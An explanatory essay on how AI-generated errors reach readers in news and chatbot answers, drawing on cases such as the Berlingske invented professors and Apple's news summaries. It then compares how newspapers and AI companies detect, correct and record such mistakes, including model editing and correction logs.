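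On 14 April the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who switch parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The quotation was actually an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as his words. In it he demanded that the politicians resign that night, but in the real quotation that later replaced it, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove them. The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so an editor would have had little reason to doubt the quotation. The day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader named Iris told the reporter on Bluesky that the line did not appear in Poilievre's March speeches. The same check before publication would have caught the error. The Times corrected the article on 1 May and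 said in a note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, but did not mention the editors.

In May the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article citing three professors on whether the country should purify its drinking water or ban pesticides. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that a journalist from a rival paper, Information, could not find two of them, and that the third worked at a different university and had never spoken to Berlingske. An employee had used an internal AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier Berlingske article, but apparently never gave it the article, and the tool made up the experts. Their names and titles would have looked plausible to an editor, but asking the employee when the interviews took place, or looking the professors up on their universities' websites, would have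 caught the invention.

The article also misquoted a report by Denmark's economic council. The council had written that purification would have to become very cheap to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty" about both estimates. The published quotation left out the uncertainty, but what remained was almost entirely the council's own wording. Someone who remembered the report might well have missed the omission unless they compared the two sentences side by side.

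In these three cases, nobody seems to have compared the AI's output with its source before publication, so they show people breaking a rule but tell us little about how well the check works when someone does it. Berlingske's editor-in-chief, Tom Jensen, said the employee had broken the paper's guidelines (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*). In 2025, Politiken, another Danish paper, similarly published an AI-written fact box full of errors without the human check its procedures required.

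The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses a "Content Scaling Agent" to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences, and it told its journalists that the tool does not add, change or invent facts. In April the Sacramento Bee used it for an article on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake, according to *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) in the Columbia Journalism Review. A McClatchy executive described the problem more mildly, saying that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. The paper removed the line soon after publication.

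These reviewers had the whole AI text and knew the facts better than any outside editor could. Reading for anything that seemed wrong was not enough to catch the error, because every part of the sentence was familiar to them. They would have had to trace each statement back to the woman who made it.

### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Tobitt's list runs to dozens of cases, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted articles the same publishers printed without a known error, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Ars Technica, the Times and Berlingske published false quotations attributed to people whom an outsider could contact or look up, but a wrong date in the eighth paragraph might never be noticed.

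Two publishers have looked more systematically. After the Berlingske case, an outside consultant examined the employee's other articles since the start of the year and found no more errors of the same kind, only small mistakes unrelated to AI in four articles. That is reassuring, but only about one employee. An earlier case that Tobitt describes, at the technology site CNET, had a worse result. In November 2022, CNET's editors began using an AI tool to write short explainers about money, and edited every draft before publication. After outsiders found errors, the site audited all 77 stories and corrected 41 of them, or 53 percent. Many of the corrections were minor, such as fixing an incomplete company name. The audit counted only errors the editors had missed, so it doesn't show how many they caught, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

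### How many errors reviewers catch

Experiments can measure this, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. None of those described here studied journalists.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, recruited 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and health care. Each judged 15 AI answers to reasoning problems, and seven of the answers reached a wrong conclusion. The participants recognised 25 percent of the short wrong answers, 54 percent of the medium-length ones and 31 percent of the long ones. Random guessing would have caught half on average. The participants accepted wrong short answers about as often as right ones (75 and 71 percent), so their approval was no guide to whether a short answer was right.

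The effect of length is doubtful, because there were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, or two or three of each, and some problems may have been harder than others. People also could not settle these problems by checking a source. The general finding is still discouraging, because the reasoning in each wrong answer was sound and only the conclusion was false, yet most people accepted it.

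Seeing an AI's verdict can also make experts worse at a job they normally do well. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which presumably built trust. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes people trust AI even more, but found no study that tested this directly.

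Evidence from medicine is also encouraging. Speech-recognition software makes many mistakes when doctors dictate notes, but human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*. Dictation may be easier to check than a chatbot's answer about bus fares, though, because the speaker can remember what they said and a misheard word often turns the sentence into nonsense.

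Part of the problem is that reviewers check few sources. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an AI's clarifying questions before getting its response spent less time reviewing it, 55 seconds on average, than people who were asked none. They were quicker with both right and wrong responses. Both groups opened only one or two sources per response. An editor who has helped shape a draft through several rounds of instructions might relax in the same way. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents said they verified 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely. Some may have been sensibly skipping safe passages, but the survey couldn't distinguish this from complacency.

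The clearest evidence on what happens when reviewers skip checks comes from software. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed AI-written drafts about company accounts and could look up individual lines in the original statements. With no lookups, it caught none of the 25 faulty drafts. It caught 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but they face the same difficulty, because a wrong figure can look as plausible as the right one until someone opens the accounts. An editor with a minute per text has time for perhaps one lookup. There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects people reviewing AI text.

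### How AI copy differs from a colleague's

An editor who doubts a colleague's figure can ask where it came from and check the colleague's notes. A language model has no notes to show, and if the editor asks it to explain the figure, it generates more text, which may be as wrong as the draft. Asking the model to explain itself resembles Der Spiegel's mistake of asking Claas Relotius to account for his own inventions.

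AI drafts also contain errors that editors aren't used to looking for. Editors learn that one reporter is weak at percentages and another misspells names, and they check for those mistakes. Few would think to check whether a reporter who had interviewed several women had swapped their experiences. Setty writes that McClatchy's journalists now have to catch inaccuracies "they never would have introduced". In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One was surprised that an AI reviewer had misquoted the paper it was reviewing and then criticised the authors for the misquotation.

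A careless reporter tends to leave clues. An editor who sees three spelling mistakes in the first paragraph knows to check the numbers in the second. AI copy is usually free of surface errors, so the editor gets no such warning.

Finally, AI tools can give editors more text to check. Suppose an editor spends six hours a day on 12 stories, or 30 minutes on each. If an AI tool makes two more versions of every story, she has 36 texts and 10 minutes for each. McClatchy says its tool frees journalists to do original reporting, while the union at the Sacramento Bee told CapRadio (2026) that it is designed to increase the volume of content. Both could be true, but somebody still has to read the extra versions. Hospitals have found that AI drafts don't reliably save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that AI drafts of replies to patients were generally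 longer than clinicians' own replies, and that nearly all needed editing.

AI copy could be easier to edit in one respect, because software can supply the exact source passage for every sentence. A reporter would soon object if an editor demanded that.

### What helps

Since reviewers open so few sources, the screen should show each statement beside the source passage meant to support it. An editor checking a bus fare would see "A single ride costs $2.00" next to the line of the transit agency's price list that gives $2.50. Ordinary software should copy the passage from the original document, because a language model may alter it. The space beside the statement would have been empty for Berlingske's invented professors and Ars Technica's invented quotations. The McClatchy reviewers would have had the passage showing which woman said what in front of them, although they would still have had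 to read it. Specialists in Huang's *DeepFact* study became much more accurate after reviewing verdicts with their evidence, which offers some support for this layout, but nobody seems to have tested it on editors.

Showing source passages beside the statements in a draft helps less with omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI checkers on them. Together the checkers found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. *For the record* reports that clinicians also find omissions hard to spot. An editor therefore needs to read the source as well and ask what the draft has left out.

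Highlighting doubtful sentences helps somewhat. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer questions about fictional company documents using AI answers, some of which contained planted errors. Participants could open the documents and had five minutes per answer. They got 78 percent of the questions right without highlights and 84 percent with them. Using different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences raised this to 88 percent, though the gain from the extra colour could be chance.

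This was close to a best case, because the software behind the highlights had flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of 501 sound sentences. People still got about one question in eight wrong. Adding written explanations of the flags brought no measurable gain, although participants tended to rank that version most useful. A company choosing a review interface should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch with it, not just ask which one they like. In a smaller follow-up, Kamei's team deliberately swapped the labels, and accuracy was lower.

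The radiology experiment is another reason for reviewers to look up simple facts before they see the AI's verdict. Doing this for a long text would take too much time, so a compromise is to let the editor read and mark the draft once before the highlights appear. This order seems sensible, but the experiments above did not test it.

Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as measure their miss rate. In the clinicians' survey, those who had already seen the tools make errors checked more thoroughly. Similarly, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* made about seven fewer lookups when the researchers told it that 3 percent of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30 percent. As drafts improve, an editor may go days without finding an error unless some are planted. At two planted errors a day, she would see 40 in 20 working days. If she caught 30, her estimated catch rate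 would be 75 percent, plus or minus about 13 points.

### How much people can read

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a million answers a day, and each takes five minutes to check carefully. The five minutes is a rough guess based on related tasks. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) predicts that just reading one of the AI texts it compared takes nearly two minutes, and clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. An editor who checks for six hours a day would get through 72 answers, so checking everything would take nearly 14,000 editors. At 55 seconds per answer, about 2,500 editors would be enough, but they would hardly open any sources.

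Suppose the company employs 100 editors, who can read 7,200 answers a day, or 0.7 percent of the total. Assume that 5 percent of all answers contain a factual error, which makes 50,000 wrong answers a day, and that editors catch 70 percent of the errors in the answers they read. In the last row of the table, an automated checker picks the most doubtful answers, and 40 percent of those are wrong.

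| Which answers people read | Editors | Answers read per day | Wrong answers among them | Caught | Share of all wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,889 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 70% |
| A random selection | 100 | 7,200 | 360 | 252 | 0.5% |
| The most doubtful | 100 | 7,200 | 2,880 | 2,016 | 4% |

Reading answers selected as doubtful catches eight times as many errors as reading answers at random, but 96 percent of the wrong answers still get through. The company can't rely on human reviewers to make its ordinary answers accurate, but it can use them where an error would do the most harm. If 5,000 answers a day concern medical doses, voting deadlines and similar matters, about 69 editors could check every one. At the same error rate, 250 of those answers would be wrong, and the editors would catch 175 of them.

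The check prevents harm only if the system holds the answer until the check is finished, so the user waits at least five minutes, and longer if there is a queue. Someone asking about a voting deadline three weeks away can wait that long, but the system should send someone who has just taken too many tablets straight to emergency services or a poison centre.

Random sampling catches few errors directly, but it can reveal their causes. Checking 400 random answers a day takes fewer than six editors. Suppose the chatbot quotes old prices in 1,000 answers a day, or one in every thousand. In 30 days the sample would include about 12 of these errors, and the editors would catch about eight, probably enough to notice the pattern. If engineers fix the cause, they prevent 1,000 errors a day, four times as many as 100 editors would catch by reading random answers. The company can also use the sample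 to estimate the error rate, provided it allows for the errors its editors miss.

A reasonable plan would assign 69 of the 100 editors to the dangerous subjects and 6 to the random sample. The other 25 could read the 1,800 answers that the automated checker rates most doubtful and catch about 500 more errors.

A newsroom has far fewer texts and can check all of them. The editor with 36 texts a day needs two colleagues to give each one the 30 minutes she used to give each of her 12 stories. If the publisher won't hire them, it should publish fewer versions.

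## Correcting errors after publication

Scott Maier's 2005 audit found factual errors in nearly half of American newspaper stories. He then examined how many of the faulty stories the papers corrected. He followed up 1,220 stories from ten dailies, including the Miami Herald, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the San Jose Mercury News, in which sources had reported 2,615 factual errors. The papers published corrections for 23 of the stories, just under 2 percent. No paper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed stories, according to Slate.

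### Where corrections get lost

For an error to be corrected, someone has to notice it and tell the newspaper, which then has to accept the complaint and publish a correction. In all 1,220 stories in Maier's study, the source had noticed an error, but only 130 sources, about 11 percent, said they had told the paper. Maier writes in Nieman Reports that those who kept quiet thought many of the errors too small to matter. Some doubted that a correction would do much to set the record straight, and others feared that the paper would retaliate.

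The 130 complaints led to four corrections. The other 19 corrections were to stories whose sources had not complained, so someone else presumably spotted those errors. The papers corrected 3.1 percent of the stories that sources complained about and 1.7 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Maier's figures don't show whether editors rejected the other complaints or accepted them and did nothing. The second does happen. The Washington Post's ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating back to 2004, and wrote that reporters and editors could neglect such requests "with little consequence". Yet surveys show that most American newspaper journalists believe a correction always follows a detected error.

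The papers probably did somewhat better than these numbers suggest, because Maier took the sources' word that the stories were wrong. In Tillinghast's San Jose study, reporters accepted only 46 percent of sources' claims of errors in facts, spellings and numbers. If the same share of the 130 complaints was justified, the papers corrected four out of 60, or about 7 percent. Most of the errors were also minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* notes that corrections seemed more common for serious errors and front-page stories, but Maier could not confirm that pattern with only 23 corrections.

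The table below applies his rates to 1,000 flawed stories in which the source noticed the error. It leaves out corrections prompted by anyone else.

| Situation | Sources who complain | Stories corrected |
|---|---|---|
| As Maier found | 107 | 3 |
| Twice as many sources complain | 213 | 7 |
| Every source complains | 1,000 | 31 |
| No more sources complain, but the paper corrects every story they report | 107 | 107 |
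| Half complain, and the paper corrects half of those stories | 500 | 250 |

Inviting complaints changes only the number of people who complain. Unless the newspaper also changes how it handles complaints, it would correct only 3 percent of the stories even if everyone who noticed an error complained. Inviting complaints also wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices, so someone has to look for those.

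When newsrooms decide to publish more corrections, the number rises quickly. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The Washington Post cut its backlog after calling in 30 editors and other staff for "remedial training". The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes this increase to the paper's invitation to report errors by email or a toll-free telephone line, and argues that a high count is more likely a sign of rigour than of carelessness.

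### What a correction does for readers

People who see a correction usually believe it. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. They then showed each participant a second feed, randomly assigned to contain a retraction from the CBC, a critic's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither.

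Among people who saw neither tweet, 63.3 percent rated the claim as somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53.2 percent of those who saw only the critic's tweet and 19.0 percent of those who saw only the retraction. Part of the gap between the two tweets may come from their wording, because the CBC admitted that its reporting fell short of its standards, while the critic only asked why it had trusted such a source. Seeing both tweets changed beliefs less than seeing the retraction alone, perhaps because two different messages confused people.

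The experiment showed the retraction to everyone in the group, which no newspaper can do. If only one in ten readers of a false story saw the correction, and it worked as well as it did in the experiment, the share who believed the story would fall from 63 percent to about 59. A commission set up by the Knight Foundation recommended sending corrections along the same online routes as the original mistake, according to the News Literacy Project's *Trust in news sources*. This is hard to do for a newspaper story that people have shared and copied.

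The retraction also lowered trust in the CBC, by 0.11 points on a four-point scale. In standardised terms, that is about an eighth of the effect on beliefs. Participants who saw both the retraction and a critic's tweet exposing the error trusted the CBC about 0.1 points less than those who saw only the critic's tweet. The order of the tweets made no measurable difference. An editor who cares only about the outlet's reputation therefore has a small incentive to stay silent.

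Other experiments also suggest that corrections don't raise trust. Freitag and colleagues describe a Swedish experiment in which a correction did not increase readers' trust in a story, though the error, about the cost of a water park, was trivial. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two Chilean experiments in which fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in news. Those fact-checks addressed political misinformation, not a newsroom's own errors.

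These findings describe reactions to one or a few messages. An outlet that corrects itself openly for years might earn a reputation for honesty. In a 2018 Pew survey, 68 percent of Americans thought news organisations try to cover up their mistakes, and nobody seems to have tested whether years of open correction would change their minds.

### Whether newsrooms become more careful

The most valuable effect of corrections would be fewer mistakes in later stories. In Nieman Reports, Maier writes that error rates "fall markedly" when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when newsrooms hold reporters and editors accountable for mistakes, but he names no study for either claim. No published study seems to have measured a newsroom's error rate before and after it began to correct more openly.

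Such a study would be expensive. By the formula used earlier for chatbot audits, it would need about 1,550 returned questionnaires before the change and another 1,550 after it to detect a fall from 48 to 43 percent in the share of stories with a factual error. Maier's 2005 audit, the largest ever, had 3,287 across all its newspapers.

The long series of newspaper audits gives little sign that inviting and printing corrections reduces errors. By the time of Maier's follow-up, nearly all the papers he studied invited readers to report mistakes, and most printed corrections in a fixed place. Yet the 2005 audit found one of the highest error rates in the series. Staff cuts or faster publication may have offset any benefit from these practices, so the high rate is only weak evidence that they don't help.

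A newsroom might learn little from its corrections. In the invented bus story, a notice that the fare will rise by 25 percent, not 50, corrects the figure but doesn't explain why the reporter got the calculation wrong or why no editor did the division. Alexander noted that correction rates did not typically come up in performance evaluations. A newsroom that recorded the cause of each error and changed its routines accordingly would be more likely to prevent the next one.

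### What outsiders can learn from a corrections page

A public list of corrections lets people outside a newspaper look for patterns in its mistakes. Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, in *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, collected 576 corrections to 486 of the newspaper's articles on Covid-19. The typical correction came one day after publication, and the slowest took 91 days. A quarter of the corrections involved a number, and articles by ten reporters accounted for 24 percent of them all.

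About 43 percent of the corrections concerned the pandemic itself rather than details such as the spelling of a name. Of these, 54.7 percent fixed an overstatement of how bad things were and 23.7 percent fixed an understatement. Haslam and colleagues conclude that reporters' errors tended towards fear and panic.

The list can't support that conclusion on its own, because it contains only the errors the Times corrected. Suppose the reporters had overstated and understated the danger equally often, but the paper corrected 4.6 percent of the overstatements and 2 percent of the understatements. The list would show the same imbalance. Readers who think the press exaggerates may complain more. The direction of an error was also partly a matter of judgment. For example, the two people who classified the corrections counted a reopening date that was too late as an overstatement. They agreed with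 each other only moderately well.

Counting corrections by author can count the same correction more than once. When an article had several authors, Haslam's team attributed its corrections to each of them, so the study's overall totals for the direction of errors add up to 690, although there were only 576 corrections. A reporter who wrote hundreds of articles on Covid would also collect more corrections than an equally careful colleague who wrote ten.

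Despite these limits, the list gave outsiders something definite to analyse and argue about. They can't do the same for a chatbot unless its owner publishes a comparable list of wrong answers.

### One report can repair many answers

More chatbot errors than newspaper errors go unnoticed, because the person who reads a wrong answer is often the one least able to recognise it. But removing the cause of a wrong chatbot answer can fix it for everyone who asks later, whereas a newspaper correction fixes one story.

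Suppose an AI system tells 300 passengers in April that the bus fare is $2.00, which is the old fare. If 5 percent of them notice and a tenth of those tell the company, each wrong answer has a 0.5 percent chance of producing a report. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent, and one is enough if the company acts on it. If only ten people receive a wrong answer, the chance is about 5 percent. User reports can therefore reveal common errors quite well, but they will miss most rare ones, and a rare error can be very damaging to the person it concerns.

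### Four places to repair an AI answer

When the passenger's report arrives, the company has no single faulty text to change. It can make a repair in four places.

The first is the document the chatbot read. If an old travel guide gave the fare as $2.00, the company can ask its publisher to update the page. An update would help every chatbot that reads the page, but the publisher may refuse, and other sites may have copied the old fare.

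The company controls its search index, so it can remove the guide or rank the transit agency's price list above it. It can also store a short correction for the model to read whenever someone asks about this fare.

A filter can block a draft that gives the fare as $2.00. This is quick but crude, since it may also block a true answer about what the ride cost last year. A filter on a person's name would block true answers about everyone else with that name.

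Finally, the company can change the model so that it gives $2.50 without looking anything up. It can do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected examples, or by model editing, which makes a small change to the model's internal numbers (its weights) to alter one fact.

The 300 passengers would not learn from any of these repairs that they have the wrong fare. Craig Silverman has criticised news organisations that "scrub" their errors online by deleting a story without explanation. An AI company does much the same when it fixes its system without disclosing the error.

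### How well the repairs last

Changing a model's weights has worked poorly in tests. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of updating facts in several small open models. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of them, a reasoning model, answered correctly after a series of edits. ROME and AlphaEdit change the weights. SCR stores the new facts as text outside the model and looks up the relevant one for each question.

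| Method | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded question | Related facts | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 45 | 15.5 |

ROME nearly destroyed the model. AlphaEdit did less damage, but the model's score on unrelated facts still fell by about half. SCR did best on the edited facts and didn't affect the unrelated ones, but it made answers slower. It still failed on one edited fact in ten and on more than half of the related facts. In the bus example, a related fact might be the price of ten single rides, which goes up from $20 to $25 with the fare rise.

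To explain the damage, Ren's team offer what they call a hypothesis that others can still disprove. A model represents information as patterns of activity, some strong and some very faint. An edit that hardly disturbs the strong patterns can overwhelm the faint ones, and the disturbance can add up with each further edit. In the team's tests, some edited reasoning models also gave the new fact at first, then returned to the old one as their reasoning continued.

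When one fact in a model is edited, more capable models may be better at updating the facts that depend on it. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models do this better. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that recent chat models often used an edited fact correctly when answering complicated questions, because they could combine it with other things they knew. Earlier tests had asked models to complete a sentence, which gave them no chance to reason.

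But Ye and colleagues also found that, after edits with a method called MEMIT, three models favoured the new answer over the correct one for 70 to 75 percent of other questions about the same subject. For example, a chatbot corrected to give $2.50 as the single fare might also give $2.50 as the price of a monthly pass.

An edit may also disappear when the company next trains the model. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited older open models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. In one of the worst cases, 93 percent of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 worked before fine-tuning, 50 percent worked after a light form of fine-tuning, and 24 percent worked after full fine-tuning. But in GPT-J, 99 percent of a different set of 1,000 edits worked both before and after full fine-tuning.

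When a company replaces a model, it loses any edits it made to the old model's weights. It can carry over a correction stored as text unchanged, but still has to check that the new model uses it. A stored correction is therefore better for a single fact, such as a bus fare. Changing the model makes more sense when many wrong answers have a common cause, such as ignoring the date on a page.

### Testing a repair

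An engineer learns very little from asking the original question once and seeing $2.50. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes a common three-part test, using Superman as an example. The first question is which fictional universe he belongs to, and the second is the same question in different words. Both should get the new answer. The third question is who has hit the most home runs in baseball, and its answer should stay the same as before.

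Because Ye's team found spillover, the bus fare test should include a further question about a neighbouring fact, such as the price of the monthly pass. It should also include a calculation based on the new fare and a version in each of the city's main languages. The engineer should run all of these both with and without web search.

The company should also ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. A repaired system that still gives the old fare 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of answering 20 times without an error (0.95²⁰), but only a 5 percent chance of answering 60 times without one. The company should ask the same questions again after every change to the model or the search index.

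Corrections go out of date too. A stored note that gives the fare as $2.50 will be wrong when the fare next rises. Each note therefore needs a source and a date by which a person or an automated checker will check that source again.

### Apple withdraws its news summaries

A company that can't repair a feature can switch it off. In late 2024 Apple's iPhones began using AI to shorten notifications from news apps. One summary, which looked like a BBC alert, falsely told readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries, then suspended them for news apps.

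MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* (2025) describes two more errors in Apple's AI summaries, both from a single day in early January. One summary said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before the final was played. Another garbled a story about a Brazilian tennis player and said that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

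The suspension immediately stopped new errors in those apps, which a better label would not have done. But it also removed every accurate summary, and it did not correct earlier errors by informing readers that Mangione was alive.

Apple's AI summaries of news notifications returned in autumn 2025. Users who turn them on see a red warning that the summaries may change a headline's meaning, and can report bad ones, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. A month later, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* noted that Apple had not said much about what had changed. Its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps, but could not recall any in the new version.

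That is encouraging, but it is one person's experience. The research group AI Forensics later tested Apple's summaries for stereotypes and found that the model made things up in 15 percent of test scenarios. A Google model a third of its size did so in 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. The scenarios were not ordinary headlines, so the results don't show whether the news summaries have improved. If Apple had published its error rates from before the suspension and after the return, readers would know.

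### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply.

In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, took Holmen's case to Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025). European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. In its complaint, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, with notice to everyone who received the output,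 and suggests a fine.

A newspaper could delete such a sentence from its archive. ChatGPT's model made up the story, so the sentence was probably never stored in it. OpenAI could delete the copy in Holmen's chat history, but the model might still produce the story for someone else.

ChatGPT now searches the web for information about people and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, noyb told the news agency AFP (Dawn, 2025). Web search appears to have solved the immediate problem, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system. Asking about Holmen many times with search switched off would show whether the model still produces the story.

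The case is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it. The last update on noyb's list dates from June 2025. Lawyers also disagree about whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement comes across as fact or fiction. If the regulator decides that the answer about Holmen was not personal data, the duty to rectify would not apply to it. Until there is a decision, the European right to rectification remains largely untested against invented answers like this one.

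### A correction record for an AI service

An AI company doesn't have to wait for a regulator to keep a correction record. Each entry should contain enough detail for someone else to check that the error was real and that the repair worked. An entry for the bus fare might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Correct statement | A single ride has cost $2.50 since 1 April |
| Error | Some answers gave the fare as $2.00 |
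| Evidence | Transit agency's price list, read on 20 April |
| How the company found out | A passenger's report on 18 April |
| Answers affected | About 300, from 1 to 20 April |
| Cause | Search ranked an old travel guide above the price list |
| Repair | Removed the guide from the search index on 20 April |
| Test | 60 out of 60 reworded questions answered correctly on 21 April; repeat after every model change |
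| Notice to users | Note added to 255 conversations on 21 April |

The line in each entry that gives the cause is the most likely to prevent other errors. If fifty entries showed an old page outranking an official one, the company would know what to fix next. Newspapers' corrections rarely give the cause, which may be one reason there is so little sign that newspapers learn from them.

The public should be able to read and search the entries, but not the conversations behind them. An entry about Holmen could report a false claim that a private person had been convicted of murder, without naming him, since naming him would spread the claim further. He should be able to see the full entry. Auditors need access to a sample of the original answers, or they would have to trust the company's account of its own mistakes.

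Notifying past users is harder. The company first has to find the wrong answers in its logs, probably with an automated checker. Suppose 600 people asked about the fare in those three weeks, and half got the wrong answer. A checker that catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct ones would flag 240 wrong answers and 15 correct ones, which gives the 255 notes in the table. A note that only states the current fare does no harm to the 15 people who already had it right. The company can't reach the 60 people whose wrong answers the checker missed, or anyone who has deleted the conversation or used the chatbot without an account. It should not keep conversations that users want deleted just to correct them.

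A company can't message everyone about every error either. In the earlier example, 50,000 of the chatbot's million daily answers contain a factual error, and people would soon ignore that many alerts. For most errors, a note in the saved conversation is enough, since the passenger will see it on returning to check the fare. A direct message makes sense when the mistake could injure someone, cost them a lot of money or make them miss a deadline, and there is still time to act on the correction. A false accusation against a named person also justifies a message, because everyone who read the answer may think worse of that person. In the same example, the editors miss about 75 wrong answers a day on subjects such as medical doses and voting deadlines, and not all of those would need a message.

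The company should write these rules down before it needs them. Freitag's experiment suggests that admitting an error slightly reduces trust, so a company that decides case by case will be tempted to judge each error too small to mention.

A long record of corrections should not count against a company, for the reason Slate gave in defence of the Times. Outsiders need to know what share of its errors the company repairs, and an auditor could find out by repeating Maier's study on the chatbot. If a random sample of 400 answers contained 80 with errors, the auditor could report all 80 through the ordinary feedback button without disclosing the audit. A month later, the auditor could check how many the company had repaired and entered in its record. A company that repaired 40 would be far ahead of the ten newspapers, which corrected four stories out of 130.

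## Hearing complaints through an outside body

In many countries, readers can take a complaint to a press council if a newspaper ignores or rejects it. Britain's largest is the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). Most big newspaper publishers belong to it, though the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Independent do not. IPSO publishes its procedure, rulings and yearly totals, so outsiders can follow a complaint from start to finish and argue about the results.

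### From complaint to remedy

Suppose a British paper that belongs to IPSO had printed the invented bus-fare story, reporting a rise of 50 percent on 1 March instead of 25 percent on 1 April. IPSO judges complaints under the Editors' Code, whose first clause requires a paper to take care not to publish inaccurate information and to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and with due prominence.

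According to IPSO's *How to complain*, a passenger should send a copy of the story or a link to it, normally within four months. For online articles, IPSO may accept complaints for up to a year. The passenger doesn't have to appear in the story, because anyone may complain about a significant error on a general point of fact. IPSO is more cautious when the error concerns a particular person, who may not want an investigation.

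IPSO's *Our complaints process* describes what happens next:

1. Staff decide whether the complaint is within IPSO's remit and describes a possible breach of the code. If the passenger hears nothing for 21 days, IPSO has closed the case, but she can ask for a review.
2. IPSO sends the complaint to the paper, which has up to 28 days to settle it with her. The editor might offer a correction, an apology or space for a letter, or might defend the story.
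3. If they can't agree, a complaints officer investigates by putting questions to both sides, and keeps trying to mediate.
4. A committee decides whether the paper broke the code, using only evidence that both sides have seen. If it upholds the complaint, it can make the paper publish a correction or an adjudication, which is a critical ruling. The committee sets the wording, size and position.
5. The passenger can ask an independent reviewer to examine whether IPSO followed a fair procedure, but not whether the decision was right.

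The bus complaint would probably end at the second step, because the paper has no defence. The passenger would get her correction, and nobody would rule on whether the paper had taken enough care.

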